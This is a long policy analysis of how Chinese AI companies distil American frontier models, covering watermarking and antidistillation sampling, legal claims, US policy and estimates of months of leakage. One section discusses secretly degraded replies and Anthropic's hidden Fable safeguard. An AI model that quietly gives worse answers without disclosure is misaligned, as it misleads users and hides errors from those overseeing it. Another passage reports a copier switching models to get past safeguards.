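Enforcement also costs the provider money, because distillers pay for what they use. Anthropic said it had given up meaningful revenue by turning away trillions of tokens of their traffic. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, each trillion would have brought in $10 million. A provider that does nothing keeps that income and may also gain the business that stricter competitors refuse. Anthropic has urged other developers and cloud platforms to adopt similar defences, since distillers could otherwise move to the least protected model of similar ability.

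### Making answers less useful for training

Marking outputs with a hidden watermark does not stop a rival from training on them, but it may later help to prove that the rival did. It need not make the service much worse for honest customers. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite a teacher's reasoning so that any student trained on it would carry a detectable signature. They report that detection was reliable, with almost no false alarms, and that the teacher's answers stayed correct. As with other watermarks, a model could also match because watermarked text entered its training data by accident.

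A more ambitious idea is to change the text so that a student learns little from it, or even gets worse. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, developed the best-known method. The provider does not know which student a rival will train, so it uses a small model of its own, called the proxy, as a stand-in. Before answering any questions, it calculates which small change to the proxy's parameters would most increase its errors on a chosen task, such as mathematics. It saves a second copy of the proxy with that change. Then, for every token $x$ that the teacher might write next, it compares the two copies:

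$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\log q'(x) - \log q(x)}{\epsilon}$$

Here $q(x)$ is the original proxy's probability for the token, $q'(x)$ is the damaged copy's, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the change. A positive score means that the damaged copy gives the token a higher probability. Training a student on that token should therefore push the student in the same harmful direction. The provider uses the score to adjust the teacher's choice:

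$$P(x) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\log p(x)}{T} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\right)$$

The teacher's own probability is $p(x)$, $T$ is the temperature, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the provider favours harmful tokens. Setting $\lambda = 0$ leaves the teacher's output unchanged.

In the earlier sunset example, the teacher gave "red" a probability of 0.6, "orange" 0.3 and "purple" 0.1. Suppose their scores are −1, 0 and +1. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a temperature of 1, the probabilities become about 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20. The teacher still writes "red" most often, but it writes the harmful "purple" twice as often as before. Over thousands of tokens, small changes like this can spoil a trace as training material while leaving the final answer correct.

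Savani and colleagues tested the method on two sets of mathematics problems. Their teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. The proxy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the student was a Llama model of the same size, so the method had to work on a student from a different family than the proxy. For comparison, they also made the teacher's traces worse simply by raising its temperature, which makes its output more random.

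The goal was to make the traces so poor that a student trained on them did worse than it had before training. Raising the sampling temperature alone achieved this only when the teacher's accuracy fell to 20 percent, whereas antidistillation sampling achieved it while the teacher still got 70 percent of the problems right. Stronger protection still reduces accuracy, though, and the method requires two extra calculations by the proxy for every token, which makes each reply more expensive.

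The changes can also be visible. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports that the method sometimes made a teacher switch to another language partway through its answer to an English question. The final answer could still be correct, so testing only accuracy would miss the harm to a customer who wanted to follow the reasoning. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) therefore restricts the changes to a few influential parts of a trace and takes into account how easily a copier could notice them. Ma and colleagues found that simply instructing a language model to rewrite the traces strongly affected students without making the teacher's answers worse.

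Other researchers are less optimistic about such defences. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested nine configurations that alter or restrict outputs, on three benchmarks, and found that most gave limited protection even against the simplest copier. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) points out that earlier studies assumed a copier who asks each question once and trains on the unfiltered answers. Real companies have larger budgets and filter their data. The title of *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests that protection may also disappear when the copier trains the student model further, as a serious developer would.

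Antidistillation sampling was meant mainly for full traces, which the leading providers now hide. They could apply it to summaries or final answers instead, but customers rely on those directly. When a model works as an agent, a slightly worse choice of action might break the customer's software.

### Secretly altered replies

The three US agencies nevertheless recommended that providers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillation attempts, to reduce what the copiers gain. The argument for secrecy is that copiers would learn from an open refusal that the provider had noticed them. A copier who doesn't know that the replies are worse may spend weeks training on them. The agencies also said that the accused companies check the data they collect for countermeasures, so crude alterations would probably not fool them for long.

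The main objection to silently giving worse answers is the harm to innocent customers. A customer whose request the classifier wrongly blocks knows it and can complain or use another model, but one who unknowingly receives a worse answer may put faulty code into a product or draw the wrong conclusion from an experiment. In the illustration above, about a million innocent requests a day could receive worse answers.

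Anthropic had already faced this objection in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5. It redirected requests that looked like distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8 and told the user. But it secretly made Fable less effective on requests about developing frontier language models. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, from fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations.

Many AI researchers were furious. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted the day after the release, argued that users could no longer report the classifier's mistakes because they could not see them, so Anthropic would lose the information it needed to make the classifier more accurate and much of its incentive to do so. The essay also reported that people working on AI safety were hesitant to use Fable at all because they could not tell whether their research would trigger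 the safeguard. By 11 June Anthropic had made the safeguard visible.

A provider could spare most innocent customers by altering replies only for accounts it had already tied to a copying campaign. But if its evidence is that strong, it could also close the accounts. Secretly altering replies has an advantage over closing the accounts only while the copier keeps using them, and the provider would be charging for answers it had deliberately made worse.

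### Whether a court would enforce the terms

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson of Princeton University and Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School explain why they doubt that contractual bans on building competing models, such as OpenAI's clause 2(e), have much legal force.

A copyright licence is powerful because anyone who breaks its conditions may be infringing the copyright. Henderson and Lemley argue that this does not work for AI outputs, because most of them have no copyright to infringe. US copyright law requires a human author. The US Copyright Office concluded in a report on 29 January 2025 that writing a prompt does not normally make someone the author of the result by itself. Two months later, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court confirmed that a work cannot be registered with a machine as its only author. OpenAI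 also has the difficulty that its contract gives customers ownership of the output.

That leaves a claim for breach of contract. But contract claims in the United States fall under state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. A federal judge in California applied this principle in May 2024 in *X Corp. v. Bright Data*, a case about a company that had collected and sold public posts from X, formerly Twitter. The judge held that X could not use its terms of service to create a private copyright system for posts that belonged to its users. Henderson and Lemley think a ban on competing models is especially vulnerable, because its purpose is to protect the provider from competition. When they wrote, some developers had suspended accounts for violating such terms, but none had sued to enforce them.

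Other courts have been more favourable to providers. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced the licence on a telephone directory sold on CD-ROM, even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. It reasoned that a contract, unlike a copyright, binds only the people who accept it. A distiller with an API account has accepted the terms, unlike someone who reads a public web page. But in 2022 an appeals court in New York held that copyright law overrode a contract claim by the lyrics site Genius against Google, so the outcome may depend on where a provider sues.

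A provider may have a stronger case if it sues over how the customer obtained access rather than how the customer used the text. Opening accounts under false names could support a claim of fraud. Once the provider has clearly withdrawn permission, it may also have a claim under computer-misuse law. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found a company liable for continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. The account bans described above could therefore strengthen a later lawsuit, even when they fail to keep the distiller out.

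Two cases from February 2025 are relevant to distillation but don't settle whether it is lawful. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a judge held that Ross had infringed copyright by using summaries from a legal database to train a competing search tool. Ross appealed. People had written those summaries, so the ruling offers little help to the owner of a language model. In the other case, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued a rival, Pathway Medical, accusing it of using false credentials to extract the hidden instructions for OpenEvidence's model. That dispute concerned trade secrets in the instructions, whereas distillation copies what the model can do.

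Even a provider with the law on its side would have to prove who controlled the accounts and what they did with the replies, and then collect damages. A company that bought saved conversations from a data vendor may never have accepted the provider's terms. DeepSeek is in Hangzhou, where a US judgment would be hard to enforce. Alibaba is more exposed because it has business operations in the United States and shares listed in New York, as Anthropic pointed out to US lawmakers.

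### The charge of a double standard

Critics of OpenAI's complaint pointed out that OpenAI had trained its own models on other people's work without asking. The *New York Times* had sued OpenAI and Microsoft over this in December 2023. OpenAI argues that training on publicly available material is fair use, an exception in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission.

Any copyright claim OpenAI might make against DeepSeek is weaker if companies may train on copyrighted novels and newspaper articles, since a model's answers mostly have no copyright. Courts have so far given AI developers some support for such training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over the pirated copies.

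The comparison is less useful against a contract claim, because most authors whose books ended up in training data had no agreement with OpenAI, while an API customer accepts the terms before receiving anything. But websites also have terms, and in June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic, accusing it of collecting users' posts for training in breach of Reddit's user agreement. A provider would be in a stronger position to ask courts to enforce its own ban on training if it had respected other people's bans.

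The national security argument for limiting distillation depends little on whether OpenAI treated novelists fairly. A government worried about a rival state's military has reason to limit distillation either way.

### What the US government has done

In the memo that Michael Kratsios wrote for the White House on 23 April 2026, the administration promised to share information about the campaigns with American companies, help them coordinate and work with them on best practices, according to ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. It also said it would explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable, but Uren was unimpressed by a commitment only to explore measures. Sharing information could still help, because no single provider sees all of a campaign that uses several providers.

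A day later, the State Department sent a cable telling American embassies and consulates to raise concerns about distillation with foreign governments and warn them about the risks of using the resulting models, as Reuters reported in Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). The department also said in the cable that distilled models match the originals on selected benchmarks but "do not replicate the full performance of the original system". If that is right, distillation transfers less ability than the benchmark scores suggest. But the department had a reason to emphasise the models' weaknesses, because it wanted to discourage other countries from choosing Chinese models.

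In mid-June, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department planned a much harsher step. It would add more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, to its Entity List, which restricts what American businesses can supply to them. According to Uren, the administration held back to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. Zhou (2026) reported in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that the government had still taken no such action over distillation by October. A listing would mainly punish the accused companies, because they already reach American models through accounts under other names.

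Members of Congress have proposed several laws:

| Proposal | Position in autumn 2026 | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Before the House | Copying of American models by foreign companies |
| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Introduced on 1 October | Federal agencies' use of Chinese models and of software built on them |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Proposed, not law | The Defense Department's use of Chinese models and models derived from them |

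Only the first targets distillation. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged Congress to pass it and called for Entity List sanctions as well, arguing that delaying Chinese developers would give American companies more time to make their models safe. The other two would reduce the Chinese companies' sales to the US government but would not stop anyone from collecting Claude's answers. An American company that builds its product on an open-weight Chinese model could also lose federal customers.

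In April, a House Foreign Affairs Committee report called for heavier civil and criminal penalties because, it said, companies treat the current ones as a cost of doing business. OpenAI has also asked Congress for legislation and stronger export controls. Such requests serve the providers' commercial interests in addition to any public interest. According to Zhou, David Sacks has suggested that providers' own defences could reduce the need for government intervention.

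### China's response

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusations "groundless". In September, eSecurity Planet reported, China's commerce ministry said that distillation is a widely used and neutral technique and that the US accusations had no basis in law. The ministry is right about the technique, since American companies routinely distil their own models, but this does not answer the charge that Chinese companies used false accounts and broke their agreements.

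China has also tried to deter the United States from imposing penalties. In July it told Washington to stop politicising technology and trade (China Daily, *US warned over AI sanctions threat*, 2026). By mid-September it was threatening "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026). The US administration had already dropped the June blacklisting to protect relations with Beijing, so a threat of retaliation makes it less likely to try again.

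### The export controls on Mythos and Fable

The US government briefly restricted access to the most capable American models by placing export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and that customers would regain access. Fable 5 had been on general sale only since about 9 June, so its customers lost access for three weeks at most.

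The controls were probably the most effective limit on distillation yet tried, because they cut off rivals' access to the models. But Uren points out that they worked only by cutting off practically everyone else too. For those weeks Anthropic lost the income from its best product, and American businesses lost a tool that their foreign competitors also lacked. The controls also could not recover answers that distillers had already collected.

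A milder rule would let ordinary customers keep their access and try to exclude only the rivals. Uren doubts this would work for long, because a large and profitable resale trade already supplies American models to users in China, most of whom have no interest in distillation. He expects the resellers to adapt to any restriction short of an outright ban.

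## How much metered access would leak to a rival state

A rival state that bought access on the scale of Alibaba's 2026 campaign would probably save its AI developers about a month. This is a rough central estimate, and defensible assumptions give anywhere from one day to six months. The biggest unknown, which matters more than price or volume, is how much of the same ability the developers would have gained by then without the access.

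### What the tokens would cost

The calculation's small case is the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026, and its large case is the 151 million that Anthropic later attributed to Alibaba for May to July. Both cases assume that each exchange contains 1,000 to 10,000 output tokens.

The table's price of $25 per million output tokens for a flagship model is also partly an assumption. It is less than half of what OpenAI charged for o1 in January 2025. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, lists $4.50 for GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. Uren reports that grey-market discounts let customers in China pay as much as 70 to 90 percent less than the official price.

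| | 150,000 exchanges | 151 million exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 150 million to 1.5 billion | 151 billion to 1.5 trillion |
| Cost at $25 per million | $3,750 to $37,500 | $3.8 million to $38 million |
| Cost with a 70% discount | $1,125 to $11,250 | $1.1 million to $11 million |
| Cost with a 90% discount | $375 to $3,750 | $0.4 million to $3.8 million |

These totals leave out input tokens, which can be expensive for agents because each request repeats the earlier part of the session. Providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored. At GPT-5.4 mini's prices, 50,000 stored input tokens cost about as much as 830 output tokens. Including them would nearly double the cost of an exchange with 1,000 output tokens but add 8 percent to one with 10,000.

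Resellers can charge so little because they collect free sign-up credits in bulk, split one subscription among several people, and sell saved conversations as training data. According to Anthropic, they also use stolen payment cards and API keys. Uren notes that some resellers cheat by charging for a frontier model and answering with a cheaper one. A company that trains on those answers is copying a weaker model than the one it paid for.

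Even at the full assumed price, the large case costs at most $38 million, plus the cost of input. Almost any state with an AI industry could afford that, so charging for access does very little to limit leakage.

### How much of the text would be useful

DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on about 800,000 samples. The small case has 19 percent as many exchanges, and the large case has 189 times as many. But many exchanges yield no new training example. If only one in ten does, the small case provides 15,000 examples and the large case provides 15 million, or 19 times R1's set. If only one in a hundred does, the large case still provides nearly twice as many examples as DeepSeek used.

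Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, made a similar calculation in the Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that the traffic Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February came to 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought a set ten times larger would be reasonable. Even at the low estimate, the two companies could have discarded 85 percent of their text and still had enough for a set the size of Olmo 3's.

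Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, and he is probably right about the model as a whole. But 15,000 usable examples are fifteen times as many as *s1* used to raise a model's mathematics score by 23 points, so a small purchase could noticeably improve one narrow skill. Buying more mainly lets the copier cover more skills.

At that point the copier may run out of good prompts before it uses up the answers it can get. Lambert wrote in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that fine-tuning sets have typically contained about a million prompts, and that getting the prompts is often the hardest part. This helps explain why the companies Anthropic accused were forwarding their own customers' requests.

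### How far behind Chinese models are

Converting a gain in ability into months requires knowing how far behind the rival is. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April 2026. The lag looked more like two months on the tests DeepSeek chose to report. The model did worse on tests DeepSeek had not reported, including private ones its developers could not have prepared for. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that Zhipu's June model roughly matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

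The estimated lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3, announced on 16 July, behind the US frontier depends even more on the measure used. K3 tied OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then a week old, on Arena's text leaderboard, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index weighted towards agents and short programming tasks. The lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index, using preliminary scores.

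Those figures measure how long ago an American model first reached K3's level. Another measure is how long Moonshot will take to reach the American level. On scaling01's projection, Moonshot would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April, in late December 2026, a lag of 8.6 months. This lag is a forecast, but it is a better measure of how long the leader keeps its advantage.

When the leading models all score near the top of a test, a few points can represent months of work, so raw scores can understate the gap between US and Chinese models. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) puts that gap at 2.7 percent, citing Stanford University's AI Index.

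The gap may have narrowed in the first half of 2026. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, a category Chinese companies lead, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap may now be widening again. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that it could reach nine months, and named export controls and the crackdown on distillation among the causes.

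### From ability to months saved

The leakage in months, $M$, can be written as a product of four quantities:

$$M = G \times f \times c \times s$$

$G$ is the gap, in months, that the rival would face with no access at all. Training on the purchased answers closes a share $f$ of that gap on the skills the rival copies, and those skills make up a share $c$ of overall ability. $s$ is the share of the gain that the rival could not have achieved by then through other means, such as its own reinforcement learning, hiring experts to write examples or copying an open model.

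$G$ cannot be observed directly because Chinese companies have had at least covert access throughout. The central estimate sets $G$ at 9 months, slightly more than the 8 that CAISI measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It sets $f$ at 40 percent, near the lower end of the 36 to 61 percent that Kopiczko and colleagues found when they trained the larger of their student models on the actions and summaries of a model whose reasoning was hidden. Their students were weak, and a strong one may gain less. The other two values, 50 percent each, are judgements based on little data.

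With those values, the large case saves $9 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.9$ months. If the copied skills in the small case make up only 10 percent of overall ability, the saving is 0.18 months, or about five days. A thousand times as many exchanges therefore leak only five times as much capability, because the extra text goes into broader coverage and repetition.

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the large case and leaves the others at their central values.

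| Assumption | Low | Central | High | Months saved, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap without access, $G$ | 4 months | 9 months | 14 months | 0.4 to 1.4 |
| Share of the gap closed on copied skills, $f$ | 20% | 40% | 60% | 0.45 to 1.35 |
| Share of overall ability they make up, $c$ | 20% | 50% | 80% | 0.36 to 1.44 |
| Share of the gain unavailable elsewhere, $s$ | 10% | 50% | 90% | 0.18 to 1.62 |

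The last row changes the answer most, by a factor of nine. A tenfold change in tokens per exchange changes the bill tenfold but hardly affects the months saved, because even the low figure provides plenty of text.

If $f$, $c$ and $s$ all took their high values, access would close 43 percent of the gap. CAISI measured a gap of 8 months, so the gap without access would be about 14 months, and leakage would be about 6 months. If all three took their low values, leakage would be about one day.

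These estimates also explain why the question is so hard to settle from benchmark scores. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its index since September 2024. At that rate, the central estimate of 0.9 months is worth about one point, which is too small to detect in any one model's score because the margin of error is usually two or three points. Six months would be worth about seven points and would be much easier to detect, if anyone could observe the same company without access.

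### The dispute over distillation's importance

The US agencies that accused six Chinese companies in September believe the effect is large. CyberScoop quotes them as writing that distillation campaigns form "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They also objected that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out data obtained by distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

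The objection about cost is correct but does not change the $5.6 million figure much. If DeepSeek had bought all 800,000 of R1's fine-tuning samples from OpenAI, at 10,000 tokens each and at o1's full price, it would have paid $480,000, less than 9 percent of that figure.

A more substantial argument is that distillation may help explain how Chinese developers stay within months of the frontier with far less computing capacity. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the US share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. But the article concedes that outsiders can hardly measure how much any campaign improved a model.

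Lambert accepts the point about chips but draws a more modest conclusion. He writes that an API lets a company that has money but cannot buy enough processors rent more computing power. He still does not consider distillation crucial to the Chinese companies' fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, because copied examples are only the start of that work and the strongest model is often not the best teacher. He thinks distillation helps most when a company enters a new field, such as research-level physics problems, where American models are far ahead. He expects it to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance.

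*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026) makes the strongest version of the sceptical case. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that also trains on other models' outputs. He argues that copied answers mostly help a model get started on a type of problem, and that the large gains come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. Without copied answers, he says, a company could sample many attempts from its own model, train on the best ones and repeat, which would work but use more computing power. The company could also pay Chinese experts to write out their reasoning, much as American companies pay specialists through data suppliers. He thinks companies copy because hiring people is slow and expensive.

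Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly predicts that ending distillation would set Chinese labs back temporarily, and that it would hurt independent start-ups most because large technology companies have more data of their own.

These positions are less opposed than they sound, because a company could rely heavily on distillation today, as a cheap and convenient method, without needing it. The agencies' evidence about the scale of the campaigns bears on how much companies use distillation, while leakage depends on whether they need it. R1-Zero supports the sceptics for mathematics, since DeepSeek reported strong results without any worked examples. But neither Lambert nor Beren measured what a company loses when it stops copying, and Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse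 Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures quantifies distillation's role in China's AI sector.

The defences that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in the autumn of 2026 could help show whether distillation is the core of Chinese development. If it is, and the defences work as well as the companies report, Chinese models should fall noticeably further behind in 2027. Chip shortages could have the same effect, so the clearest evidence would come from comparing Chinese companies that relied heavily on American models with ones that did not.

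### Whether the companies that took more have better models

The available figures do not show that the heaviest users of Claude have the best models, as we would expect if purchased answers were the main source of quality. In Anthropic's counts for mid-2026, Alibaba made the most exchanges per day, followed by DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. But scaling01 ranks Moonshot's K3 clearly above the other three companies' flagships, and CAISI judged Zhipu's GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

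This is weak evidence against a large effect. The comparison covers only four companies over different periods, and text collected in July could not have helped a model released in June. K3 is also nearly twice the size of DeepSeek V4. Companies further behind may copy more because they have more to gain, which would hide a real benefit.

DeepSeek's lag behind American models roughly doubled during 2025, when the agencies say it was distilling them. On Epoch's index, R1 scored 139 in January, two points above o1-mini, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored just under 145 in December, almost the same as Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from eight months earlier. The margins of error are wide, and the lag might have grown even more without the copying. Still, if distillation was helping DeepSeek that year, it was not enough to keep the company as close to the frontier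 as it had been with R1.

In some of the specific cases alleged, there was also little time for distillation. Lambert doubts that Claude Fable 5, as a teacher model, had any effect on K3, although the White House accused Moonshot of distilling it. Fable went on sale only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3, and export controls made it unavailable for part of that time.

### Which abilities leak fastest

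CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives a rough picture of where Chinese models have caught up. All scores are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Math Tournament problems | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified, public software faults | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
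| PortBench, a private software test | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench, attacks on browser software | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The gap has almost disappeared in exam-style mathematics and science. These abilities are also the easiest to copy, since a question and its worked solution fit in a single exchange and a computer can often check the result. But near parity doesn't show how much was copied, because companies can get the same gains from reinforcement learning and the mathematics test is too easy to separate the models.

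Short programming and tool-use tasks probably come next, judging by the gains of the student models in Kopiczko and colleagues' work. The gap is much wider on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a whole command-line program in another programming language without seeing the test cases. To succeed there, a model must work reliably over many steps, and a student may imitate this without being able to recover from its own mistakes.

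Chinese models have made the least progress on the most difficult cyberattacks, which may mean that this capability has leaked least. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the British and American government institutes found K3 well below the leading models. It scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, against an average of 76.2 percent for the leading American models. K3 never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the American models did so in 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

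The Decoder suggests that this pattern supports the distillation accusations. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests about cyberattacks, so Moonshot would have found few good answers to copy. The institutes tested the American models with their system-level safeguards turned off, so they measured an ability that ordinary customers cannot buy. Anthropic's account of Zhipu is consistent with this explanation. After Fable's safeguards frustrated its attempts, Zhipu switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards.

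Blocked answers cannot be the whole explanation, because GLM-5.2 is also far behind on PortBench, and no safeguard stops a customer from asking Claude to translate a program into another language. Both gaps could reflect how hard it is to copy long and difficult work. Anthropic also says that a student model can become more useful for dangerous cyber or biological work even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. Blocking sensitive topics may therefore slow this kind of leakage without stopping it.

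The provider's safeguards do not transfer with the ability, so a rival that gains even a little ability can use it without those restrictions. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests but none of the tasks in which CAISI asked it to develop an exploit. K3 also assisted with attacks.

Models that the provider never sells are the best protected. Anthropic said it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the general public. Leakage through an API can begin only once customers have access, so if a company uses its best model internally for six months before releasing it, rivals can't copy it directly during that time.

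### Help with the rival's own research

A rival can also use a model as a research assistant, as Anthropic says Alibaba did. The estimate above leaves out this benefit, which is not limited by how much a student model can learn.

This kind of help may weaken Beren's argument. He says the hard part of reinforcement learning is building varied tasks that a model cannot cheat on, and that a company has to develop this skill itself. But a frontier model can help write and test those tasks, so cutting off access might slow reinforcement learning more than he expects, even if the training uses no copied answers.

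A simple calculation gives a rough idea of how much time access would save a rival developer. Suppose coding and analysing results make up 30 percent of the developer's work, and a frontier model makes this part twice as fast. Work that would have taken 12 months then takes 10.2. But if the rival's own model makes coding and analysis 1.5 times as fast, the job takes 10.8 months without American help. Access then saves 0.6 months on a year's work, or less if the researchers spend much of their time waiting for chips.

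All these numbers are assumptions. The one that matters most is the difference between the two models, which may already be small for some important tasks. According to scaling01, K3 is level with Fable 5 at optimising GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on AI chips. A company with K3 would lose little on that task if it lost access to Claude. The loss would be greater for work where the frontier model is much better, and it would last as long as access was denied.

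Most defences against distillation do not stop a rival from using a model for help with research. Hiding the reasoning trace does not stop an engineer from using the code, and the requests look like any other programming work. In June 2026, Anthropic secretly limited Fable to try to target this kind of use. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the company said it hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, so a visible safeguard has to be more robust and cannot be targeted as narrowly.

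### From covert use to an agreed sale

Almost all the evidence so far comes from companies that used false accounts, resellers or saved conversations. An agreed sale to a state would differ in ways that could reduce or increase leakage.

The most obvious improvement is that the provider would know its customer. According to Uren, grey-market resellers fake identity documents and sometimes travel to low-income countries to recruit real people who will pass an in-person check. In an agreed sale, the contract could require a named account for each official and a stated purpose for each department, so requests for GPU kernels from a health ministry would stand out. The provider could also put a separate watermark in its replies to the state, which would make later copying easier to trace.

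Logs would help less if the state insisted on privacy. Most governments would object to a foreign company reading their officials' requests, and might demand that the company delete the requests immediately or run the model on computers it cannot monitor. Even complete logs would not show what officials did with the replies. Any official could store them and pass them to a domestic AI company that never signed the contract.

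A volume cap would limit how widely a rival could copy the model's abilities more than it would limit the rival's first gains from copying. If 100,000 officials each received a million output tokens a year, the total would be 100 billion tokens, which would cost $2.5 million at the assumed price. If someone diverted 1 percent for training, the rival would have a billion tokens, or 100,000 answers of 10,000 tokens each. A cap low enough to prevent this would also prevent the officials from using the service for their work.

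A state could also buy far more than any company has yet taken covertly. At $25 per million tokens, $100 million would buy 4 trillion tokens, more than twice the highest estimate for Alibaba's campaign. If this raised the share of abilities covered in the formula from 50 to 80 percent, total leakage would rise from 0.9 to 1.4 months, so the sale would add about half a month to what covert access already provides.

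An open sale adds more leakage when the provider is better at stopping covert use. If defences left the rival with only enough text to cover 10 percent of abilities, covert leakage would fall to 0.18 months and an open sale would add about 1.3 months. Hidden reasoning and named accounts could reduce the leakage from a sale. If they halved the share of the gap that copying closes, total leakage under the sale would be 0.7 months, slightly less than the current covert estimate. But this would require the state's companies to stop using the grey market, which they would have little reason to do because it is cheaper and has fewer rules.

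Enforcement would probably be harder than it is now. Anthropic can close thousands of false accounts on its own, but cutting off a government mid-contract would be a diplomatic act. Hospitals and offices might depend on the service by then, and the evidence of copying would probably be disputed. China also has ways to retaliate. Just Security points to its controls on critical minerals and notes that the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. A provider's government might tolerate a good deal of suspected copying to avoid such retaliation.

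Refusing to sell would avoid those problems, but it would leave the grey market in place. It would therefore prevent only the additional leakage from an agreed sale (between 0.5 and 1.3 months in the central estimate) and any extra research help the state's developers would have received.
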